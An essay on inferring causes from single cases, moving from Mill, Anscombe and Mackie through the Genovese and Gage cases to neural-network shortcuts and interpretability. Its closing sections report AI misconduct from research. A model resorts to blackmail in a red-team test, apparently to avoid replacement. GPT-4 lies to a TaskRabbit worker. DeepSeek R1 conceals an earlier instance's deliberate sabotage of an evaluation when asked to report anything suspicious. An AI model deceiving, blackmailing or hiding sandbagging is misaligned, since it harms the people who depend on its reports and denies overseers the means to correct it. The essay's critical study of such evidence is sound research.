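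If A, B and C are followed by a, b and c, but B and C without A are followed by only b and c, then A is at least part of the cause of a.

Mill's example was a bird taken from its cage and plunged into carbon dioxide. It suffocates within moments, so there is no time for anything else to change. He noted one remaining doubt, that the handling might be responsible instead of the gas. We could check this by handling another bird just as roughly in ordinary air.

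Mill also recognised that the method establishes little about other cases. It shows that A was needed "in this instance at least", even if the same outcome has a different cause elsewhere.

John Stuart Mill was struck by how much people's willingness to generalise depends on the subject. When a chemist they trust reports the properties of a new substance, other chemists expect every sample to be the same, even after only one trial. But no number of black crows would outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey one. Presumably this is because we already know that samples of a pure substance are alike in almost everything that matters, whereas animals of one species often differ in colour. Explanations of behaviour usually resemble the crow example, because we have good reason to think that people, and prompts, differ in ways that matter.

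### Causes without known laws

Hume's principle implies that there is a general rule behind every cause, even one we have seen at work only once. In *Causation*, Sosa and Tooley (1993) write that by far the dominant view is that laws are more basic than particular causes. Their anthology includes a 1971 essay by Elizabeth Anscombe that rejects any necessary link between laws and particular causes.

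Anscombe's main example is a contagious disease. If someone has had a single contact with an infected person and then falls ill, we conclude that they caught the disease from that person. But beforehand, a doctor could have said only that they might or might not get it. We can therefore know the cause without knowing any rule about when contact leads to illness. In Anscombe's view, an effect comes from its cause much as a child comes from its parents. Any rule about what happens in similar cases would be an additional fact.

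Anscombe argued that we can say the contact caused the illness without settling whether a full list of the conditions would predict exactly who gets ill. Someone might object that there is such a list and the doctor just doesn't know it. She allowed that it may exist, but she was mainly challenging the assumption that if an effect occurs in one case and not in an apparently similar one, there must be a relevant difference between them. She accepted that looking for a difference is often sensible, but saw no reason to assume in advance that there is always one to find.

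Davidson took a position in between, in a 1967 essay that Sosa and Tooley also reprint. He held that if one event caused another, some strict law covers the two events, but we may not know what it is. The law may not even be stated in the words we used to describe the events. If a man dies from eating a certain dish, the law might concern chemical reactions and the state of his body rather than food. Davidson thought the real value of rough generalisations such as "a well-made match will light if you strike it hard enough, other conditions being favourable" is that they often give us good evidence that there is a law, even when we can't state it. He did not expect anyone to refine them until they had no exceptions.

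Anscombe and Davidson agree that someone can know that Ana's correction made Leo shout without knowing any rule about corrections and shouting. They disagree about whether two meetings could be alike in every respect and still end differently.

The software that draws each of a language model's tokens at random usually calculates its random numbers from a chosen starting value. With the same weights, prompt, starting value and order of calculation, the model produces the same response. So a law of Davidson's kind does exist for each response, but it includes billions of weights and every word of the prompt. Knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with a different prompt.

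### A needed part of a sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explained how a statement about a cause can be true and still leave much open. In his example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was a needed part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. It was not enough by itself, because there also had to be something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. It was also not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one instead.

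Mackie called this an INUS condition, for an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If A is the short circuit, X is the rest of its set, and Y stands for all the other sets that would be enough, a fire breaks out if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

"A caused this fire" means, roughly, that A and X were both present and that no set in Y was complete.

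Leo's behaviour can be described in the same way. Suppose he shouts at a colleague in exactly these circumstances:

(public correction and bad night's sleep and no warning) or insult.

The table shows four days at work.

| Day | Public correction | Bad night's sleep | Warning beforehand | Insult | Does Leo shout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tuesday | Yes | No | No | No | No |
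| Wednesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thursday | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

On Monday, Leo shouted because Ana corrected him. He had slept badly, Ana had not warned him, and nobody had insulted him. He would have stayed calm if she had kept quiet. But Leo does not always shout when someone corrects him in public, because on Tuesday and Wednesday he was corrected in public and did not shout. He also shouts for other reasons, since he shouted on Thursday when nobody had corrected him.

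Suppose Leo sleeps badly one night in five, and half of his colleagues' corrections come without a warning. If his sleep and the warnings are unrelated and nobody insults him, a public correction makes him shout 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of the time. A colleague who saw only Monday's meeting could correctly explain that the correction made Leo shout, but if they concluded that public corrections always make him shout, they would be wrong about nine corrections in ten.

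Leo's bad night was as necessary on Monday as Ana's correction. Which of them we call the cause depends on what Mackie called the causal field, the range of cases we are comparing. In one of his examples, a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now when he didn't before, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, if Ana had corrected everyone at the meeting, her correction would not explain why only Leo shouted, but his bad night might. This is close to Lipton's point about contrasts, but the choice of cause also affects what we should expect next. Someone who blames the correction will expect trouble at the next correction, and someone who blames the bad night will expect it the next time Leo looks tired, though each has identified only part of the set of conditions that led to the shouting.

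Most ordinary causal rules leave X and Y blank. We know that eating sweets causes tooth decay, even though some people have very resistant teeth and decay has other causes. Mackie compared this to knowing someone is at the door without knowing who it is. He saw these gaps as an advantage, because they explain how people can learn about causes from modest evidence. But we can't use a rule with gaps to predict how often the cause will have its effect, because that depends on how common the missing conditions are.

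His account also covers some cases where the usual counterfactual test fails. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their gang would have sent others to do it. They still caused the crime, Mackie argues, because only the set of conditions that included their actions was complete on the day. An investigator who removed Smith and Jones and saw the same outcome could wrongly conclude that they had nothing to do with it.

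The account assumes that some combination of conditions determines whether the outcome occurs. Anscombe would not accept that this is always true. Where chance plays a part, we can say at most that a set of conditions like Leo's makes shouting more likely.

### Why one case cannot give a rate

A single case can settle some general claims. If Leo stays calm after one public correction, he does not always shout when someone corrects him. Shouting once at work shows that he is capable of it, whatever he does later.

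The first kind of refutation works only against strict rules. Anscombe pointed out that when we say a substance catches fire at a certain temperature, we mean that it will unless something prevents it. Many rules about people work the same way. One good-tempered hungry person doesn't refute "hunger makes people irritable", because something may have cheered them up. In Popper's terms, the rule excludes very little until someone specifies the exceptions.

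We can learn little from one case about how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a behaviour has an unknown probability p of occurring in each trial, and it occurs in the only trial we run. The chance of this result was p. By the usual 5% standard, we can reject any value of p below 0.05, because the result would then have had less than a 5% chance. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate is therefore 5%, so the true rate could be 6% or 100%.

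If the behaviour occurs in all of n trials, the chance of that is pⁿ, and

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n).

If the behaviour occurs in every trial, the 95% lower confidence bound on its rate is 55% after five trials, 74% after ten and about 90% after 30. If only one trial is run and the behaviour does not occur, its rate could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence level.

One can also start from a prior belief, as Bayesians do. Someone who initially considers every rate equally likely will estimate the rate at two thirds after seeing the behaviour once in one trial. But most of that estimate comes from the starting assumption, and someone with good reason to think the behaviour was rare would arrive at a much lower figure.

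Even the 5% bound holds only if the investigator chose the trial before seeing the result. People often hear about a case because it was striking. If a researcher ran a model 10,000 times and published the only alarming transcript, the observed rate would be one in 10,000 and the lower bound about one in 195,000.

Researchers can easily run a prompt many times to estimate how often a model responds to it in a certain way. In Karvonen and colleagues' example, Gemma misstated the range of the code's output in 26 of 30 responses, which gives a lower bound of about 72% on its error rate for that prompt. But all 30 responses were to the same piece of code, so collecting more would not show how Gemma responds to code with other names or other arithmetic.

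To estimate how often a model does something across many prompts, researchers need to sample the prompts as well. If they choose k prompts at random and run each one m times, the variance of their estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is

variance between prompts / k + variance within prompts / (k × m).

Running the same prompts again reduces only the error from variance within prompts. Suppose a behaviour has a 90% rate on half of all prompts and a 10% rate on the other half, for an overall rate of 50%. The variance is then 0.16 between prompts and 0.09 within them. Running one prompt 1,000 times will give an estimate close to either 90% or 10%, so the typical error will be 40 percentage points. Running 100 prompts once each will reduce the typical error to 5 points with a tenth as many runs.

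### The dispute over case studies

Social scientists have argued for decades about how much anyone can learn from studying one case closely. In a guide to research design first published in 1963, Campbell and Stanley (1966) classed the "one-shot case study" as a pre-experimental design. In this design, researchers study one group once, after something has happened that might have changed it. For example, they might visit a school that has adopted a new way of teaching and find that its pupils read well.

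The psychologists considered such studies almost worthless as science because evidence requires a comparison, and this design has none. The researchers can only compare the school with their general impression of how well its pupils would otherwise have read. Even a hundred pages of careful notes about the school would leave the other side of the comparison to guesswork.

Donald Campbell partly withdrew this verdict in 1975. He had come to think that a researcher who knows one case well can test a theory against it many times. A theory that explains one fact about a community usually implies many other things about it, and the researcher can check those. If most of them are false, a good researcher will give up the theory, however well it explained the first fact. Campbell noted that people who study one case intensively often abandon the beliefs they started with.

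In *Case Studies*, Levy distinguishes a case from an observation. A single case can contain many observations. Leo's outburst is one case, but if Ana's correction caused it, he should have been calm until she spoke, directed his anger at her, and been angry about what she said. Suppose an explanation has five such implications, each twice as likely to hold if the explanation is true as if it is false. If all five hold and they are independent, they multiply the odds in its favour by 2⁵, or 32.

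A theory's implications are seldom fully independent, and a researcher can always notice the ones that hold and overlook the rest. Campbell suggested recording every theory the researcher considered, along with which of its implications held and which did not. This makes a case study much more like a test, but a favourable result still applies only to that case. Even if all five observations confirmed that Ana's correction made Leo shout on Monday, he could still stay calm if she corrected him on Tuesday.

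The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg argued in a 2006 defence of case studies that researchers can sometimes generalise from a single case if they choose it well. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in people who worked with them. The clinic looked for one workplace that followed all the safety rules on ventilation and cleanliness, instead of surveying many. If workers suffered brain damage even there, the same problem was likely in workplaces that took less care. Flyvbjerg called this a critical case.

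The reasoning is good, but it depends on already knowing how the cases compare. The clinic had to assume that better ventilation reduces the harm and that the workplace was not unusual in some other way, such as using a more toxic solvent. If the workers there had been healthy, the clinic would have learned little about dirtier workplaces. The investigation of Mythos 5 allows a similar argument. Since the model carried on with its attack despite 16 changes showing that its target was real, it would probably have carried on with fewer. The result doesn't show what the model would do in a different kind of task, because there is no reason to think that this task was the least likely to lead to an attack.

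### Refuting a claim by example

Summerfield and colleagues criticised studies of AI scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking controls. A researcher who had worked on several of those studies agreed with much of this criticism, but replied that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose.

Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because a model will show almost any tendency if the prompt tells it to. One demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something, as long as the behaviour is too sophisticated to have happened by luck. The researcher added that people can easily overrate how sophisticated a behaviour is. Controls matter least in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures. They aim to refute a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its developer's rules, and one failure is enough to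 do that.

This is logically correct. The researcher counted the blackmail test as red-teaming, and the model still sometimes resorted to blackmail without the instruction about its goals, though less often. That is enough to refute the claim that the model never blackmails anyone.

However, hardly anyone believes that a model always follows the rules, so refuting that claim again teaches us little. The researcher acknowledged this and described a more practical aim, which is that a developer's published report on a model should mention every known kind of violation that users might have to deal with. A new example serves this aim if it reveals a kind of failure not already listed.

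Researchers still need controls when they use the same example to support a different claim. We can't use the blackmail test to estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because its designers built the situation to bring out that behaviour. One transcript also can't show that the model was trying to avoid being replaced.

Researchers may need a comparison even to decide whether an example counts as a violation, because a model told to achieve its goal at all costs may only have been following instructions.

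A claim that something is possible also has to match what happened. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing, because the model could not use the web. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie to get what it needed, but not that it could have thought of hiring someone and done so by itself.

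One success after a repair is much weaker evidence than one failure before it. If a developer retrains a model that blackmailed someone in a test, and the new version behaves well on its first run of that test, it could still blackmail someone in up to 95% of runs. Thirty good runs in a row would lower that limit to about 10%, but only for that test.

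## Causal rules drawn from single cases, and how they fared

Some famous cases have become the standard evidence for a general rule, but the rule may still be wrong. Reports of the case may be inaccurate, which researchers can check against the original records. The explanation may be mistaken, which changing the supposed cause should reveal. Even a correct explanation of one case may not hold for others, so researchers have to examine those too.

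### Thirty-eight witnesses

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese near her apartment in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 law-abiding citizens had watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody had phoned the police until she was dead. Preachers, professors and journalists blamed moral decay, alienation and the dehumanising effect of cities.

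Much of the report was wrong. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) compared it with the trial transcript, other legal documents and research by Joseph De May, a local lawyer and historian. Five neighbours testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One saw the two standing close together, not fighting, and went back to bed. Another shouted at Moseley, who ran off, and Genovese got up and walked round the corner, out of sight. Moseley came back and attacked her again in a stairwell, where only one of the known witnesses could have seen them. She was still alive when the police arrived.

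It is less clear whether anyone phoned in time. Several residents later said people had called after the first attack, but most of these claims date from decades afterwards. Some neighbours probably could have helped and didn't. A prosecutor said two witnesses had behaved so badly that their testimony might have distracted the jury, and he thought more than 38 people might have heard the screams. But nobody has produced a list of the 38, and there is no evidence that they stood at their windows and watched a murder.

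The usual story also relies on hindsight. A witness who saw Genovese walk away after a neighbour shouted could reasonably have thought the shout had ended the attack.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané believed the newspaper report but not the explanation that the witnesses were indifferent. They pointed out that each witness could see lights and figures in other windows. A witness might therefore have felt less responsible, expected a smaller share of the blame, or assumed that someone else had already called. If so, people should be less likely to help when they think others are present, however much they care.

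In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested this with students who each sat alone in a room and talked about college life over an intercom. Each participant heard one speaker mention being prone to seizures and later begin to choke and beg for help. All the voices except the participant's own were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. The table shows the results for the 52 women in the main comparison.

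| Other people the participant thought were listening | Participants | Went for help before the victim's voice cut out | Average time before going | Calculated chance that at least one listener would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Many of the participants who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. The researchers also measured 16 features of personality and background, including how alienated people felt. Only the size of the community where people grew up was related to how fast they helped, and those from larger communities were slower. That fits the theory about cities, but with 16 measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

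Participants said that the other listeners had not affected what they did. This is inconsistent with the figures, as was the shoppers' denial that position had affected their choice of stockings.

The last column of the table uses a formula from the paper, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of participants who went for help and n is the number of listeners. By the time the voice cut out, a victim with five listeners would have been about as likely to get help as a victim with one, because the extra people made up for each person's reluctance. Help would have come more slowly, though, since about half the lone listeners had gone for help after 45 seconds, compared with none of those who believed that four others were listening.

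Other researchers have repeated the comparison in many settings. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others had a fairly small effect, reducing helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous or an attacker was present, so the rule inspired by the Genovese murder is weakest in emergencies like hers. In one experiment, described by *The Psychologist*, participants watched a man on a screen become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone who refused to get involved. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

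*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) analysed security-camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Most individual bystanders still stayed out of it, with an average of 16 present and fewer than four intervening.

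The 90.9% comes from clips of heated arguments as well as serious assaults, all in city centres, and a calming gesture counted as intervention. It is therefore not the chance that someone will stop a murder. Earlier studies based on police files found intervention rates from 11% to 74%.

In *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention* (2019), Liebst and others used footage of 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen to test whether each person was less likely to intervene in a larger crowd. Philpot and colleagues did not test this. Liebst's team had expected people to be more likely to intervene in larger crowds when the violence was real, but found that they were less likely to. Knowing someone involved in the conflict mattered more than crowd size.

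The evidence therefore supports a narrower rule than the one people drew from the murder. Other people's presence tends to make each bystander less likely to help, but a victim isn't necessarily worse off in a crowd. Manning and colleagues stress that the experiments don't depend on the newspaper story being true. But they think the story, which appeared in all ten of the popular textbooks they checked, has held back research on how groups help.

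### The man with the iron bar

In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. It entered under his left cheekbone and came out the top of his skull. He lived for another eleven and a half years, and textbooks now use his case to teach that the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, govern personality and self-control.

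Very little of what people say about Gage comes from anyone who knew him. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, counts four primary sources. The most important is an 1868 report by John Harlow, the doctor who treated him. It describes the change in Gage's character in fewer than 200 words. Before the accident, Gage was energetic, shrewd in business and popular with his men. Afterwards, Harlow wrote, he was fitful, profane and impatient with advice, and kept making plans and dropping them. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", and his employers would not take him back as foreman.

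Later writers turned Gage into a violent, boastful drunk who could not hold down a job, drifted around fairgrounds as a freak and died penniless. Macmillan found that this picture bore little resemblance to the Gage of the original sources. Gage did exhibit himself for a time, but according to the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, he worked with horses and coaches from 1851 until shortly before his death, first at an inn in New Hampshire and then for nearly seven years in Chile.

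Macmillan used a contemporary account of what seems to be the same Chilean route to work out what Gage's job involved. A driver had to get the horses ready by four in the morning, be polite to passengers, collect fares and then drive for 13 hours on bad roads. A permanently impulsive and unreliable man would have struggled to do this for years. Macmillan suggests that the routine may have helped Gage relearn self-control, but admits that too little evidence survives to be sure.

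The damage to Gage's brain is uncertain too. Nobody examined his brain when he died, and only his skull remains. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and colleagues fitted a model of another person's brain into a skull reshaped to match Gage's measurements, and concluded that the bar had damaged both sides. Ten years later, Peter Ratiu and colleagues scanned the real skull and concluded that the damage was to the left frontal lobe, much as Harlow had thought. Even a perfect reconstruction of the bar's path wouldn't show exactly which tissue Gage lost, because bleeding and infection must have destroyed more of it, and nobody knows exactly where the brain sat in the skull.

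Still, Gage's character seems to have changed soon after a sudden injury, and comparing him with his earlier self is better than comparing him with a stranger. We can reasonably conclude that the accident changed him, and that someone can survive the loss of part of the frontal lobes with a different personality. But he also lost his health, his looks and his job because of the accident, and any of these losses might have affected his behaviour. We can't tell from one case which part of the frontal lobes mattered, how often such injuries change people, or whether the changes last.

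The general claim that frontal damage can change someone's personality has held up better than the popular version of the case. In the 1870s David Ferrier found that damaging the front of monkeys' brains profoundly changed their behaviour. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes a modern patient, known as EVR, who had been happily married and a leader in his community. Surgery for a tumour damaged both his frontal lobes, and afterwards he lost his respect for social conventions. Patients like EVR support the claim, but they don't show how often frontal damage changes personality, because doctors are more likely to write about a patient who changed than about one who didn't.

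The same article says that Gage's memory was unimpaired, but Macmillan notes that a doctor privately recorded some loss of memory in 1849. Such errors are common. In *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, Schleim (2022) found that 92% of journal articles about Gage described a change in his personality, while 16% described his recovery and only 4% mentioned explanations other than the immediate brain damage. The Psychologist's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage* reports that most of 23 recent textbooks also contained distortions or omissions. Ferrier had already complained in 1877 that people with a pet theory to support were distorting the facts.

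### The network that learned the weather

AI researchers also tell a cautionary tale in which an army trains a neural network to pick out photographs that contain tanks. The network works perfectly in the laboratory but fails in the field. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

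Nobody has found a report of this experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story, the earliest from 1992, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict one another. The tanks appear in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, and in still others the clue is the time of day.

The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Researchers were working on tank recognition at the time, and Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published a paper on it in 1964. If Fredkin remembered correctly, people later retold his suggestion as a discovery that the network had failed.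 But his memory may be unreliable after fifty years, and a similar failure could have happened in unpublished military research.

The tank story probably survives because it is short, easy to picture and useful to teachers. Manning and colleagues say the story of the 38 witnesses survived for similar reasons, because textbook writers rely on one another's accounts and keep stories simple to hold students' interest. People who know that networks can make this kind of mistake also have little reason to check whether one made it with tanks.

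In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. It used a method that was common in image recognition before neural networks displaced it. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training data carried a photographer's tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. This is much better evidence than noticing that two sets of photographs differ in brightness, because it shows that the tag affected the classifier's answer.

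In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network for detecting skin cancer. Doctors often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with a purple surgical marker. The network correctly cleared 84% of harmless moles in pictures without these marks, but only 46% of the same moles in pictures with them. Presumably, the marks and cancer often appeared together in the pictures it had learned from.

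In other cases, researchers found the problem by testing a network somewhere new. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could do well partly by recognising where an X-ray came from. Networks could identify the institution almost perfectly. The pneumonia network ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. The third institution's patients and equipment also differed, so the fall doesn't prove that the network relied on the source of the X-ray. But testing it only on X-rays from the first two institutions would have hidden the drop in performance.

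These cases support the lesson of the tank story, that a network can get the right answers for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. They don't show that any particular network has done so. To find out, an investigator still has to change the suspected clue or collect pictures without it.

### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers can make the same mistake about what happens inside a network. To work out what a neuron responds to, they often collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a theme. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the language model BERT, using several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another had a different one. The team called this an interpretability illusion.

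Suppose a neuron responds to anything about endings. Researchers who looked only at sports reports would think it detected final scores, and those who looked only at obituaries would think it detected deaths. Each group could find dozens of examples that fitted and no exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that each collection of text they used covered only a narrow part of English, and that what the neurons encoded was much more complex than any one collection suggested. They recommended testing every interpretation on several collections.

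Researchers have developed other methods since BERT's release in 2018, but the problem remains. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find clearer features than single neurons provide, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that these features often fail to generalise. It also describes a related illusion found in 2023. Researchers who replace part of a network's activations to find where it stores a fact can accidentally trigger a different pathway to the same answer, and so misidentify the location.

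Looking at more examples can also make a simple interpretation plausible again, as with the neuron that responds to foxes and cars, which Nick Cammarata thinks detects pointy objects. Bolukbasi's recommendation to test interpretations on several datasets still applies, because an interpretation that fits one kind of text might fail on another.

The same question applies to circuits, since researchers usually find them with prompts that share one format. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words. According to their explanation, the circuit finds the name that appears twice, suppresses it and outputs the other name.

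In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues tried sentences in which both names appeared twice. A circuit that worked as described should have failed, because there was no longer a single repeated name to suppress. The model still tended to answer correctly, and so did the circuit, which used all of its original parts with a few extra connections. Wang and colleagues had therefore found parts that mattered for more than one format, but their account of what those parts do was incomplete, which tests on the original format alone could not have revealed.

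This circuit is also a single case, and others have generalised less well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits often fail to generalise, and that small changes in how researchers search for them can produce different ones. The paper attributes this partly to how many explanations fit the same data. Two circuits can match on every prompt the researchers tried and differ on the next one, so a closer fit to the original prompts won't show which circuit will generalise.

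### A lie told for consistency's sake

A 2026 investigation of an AI system's motives began with a deception that had an obvious explanation. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave models an easy mathematics test and asked them to report anything suspicious about it. The files included a note in which what seemed to be an earlier instance of the same model wrote that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. DeepSeek R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs by answering that it had seen nothing suspicious.

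When the researchers kept the reason for the tampering but attributed it to a whistleblowing developer, R1 concealed it in only 7.4% of runs. The same change at most halved the concealment rate in the other models compared. R1's result counts against the natural explanation that it objected to the weapons, because that objection should have led it to conceal the developer's tampering too.

One possible explanation comes from R1's chain of thought, where it often reasoned that it was the same model as the earlier instance, shared its values and should therefore act consistently with it. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates whether it came from its earlier self (12.2% of runs) or the developer (16.6%), so it probably didn't just find a note from itself more believable. When the researchers made R1 regenerate sentences about the earlier instance until it wrote something else, concealment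 fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Those sentences therefore seem to have had some influence, though they don't account for most of the behaviour.

Consistency alone wasn't enough either. When the earlier instance had tampered with the test just for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only one of 86 runs. R1 needed both a good reason and a supposed earlier self who had acted on it, much as Leo needed both a public correction and a bad night's sleep. Concealment was also much less common when the researchers removed the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note.

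The researchers describe lying to stay consistent with oneself as a motive unique to R1 among the models they studied, not as a general rule for language models, but their fuller results complicate this. When they varied both the reason for the tampering and who had done it, Kimi K2 Thinking also tended to deceive more for its earlier self. DeepSeek V3.2 tended to deceive more for the whistleblower, though this depended on the reason. So R1 was unusual mainly in how much it mattered who had done the tampering. It is also unclear what "consistency" means here, since R1 might have been adopting the earlier instance's values or just following its example.

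Singh, Kroiz and colleagues would not be confident predicting how often V3.2 would deceive for an untested combination of source and reason. They suggest using such predictions to measure how well investigators understand a model. An investigator could study some combinations, predict the deception rates for the others, and then run those to check the predictions.
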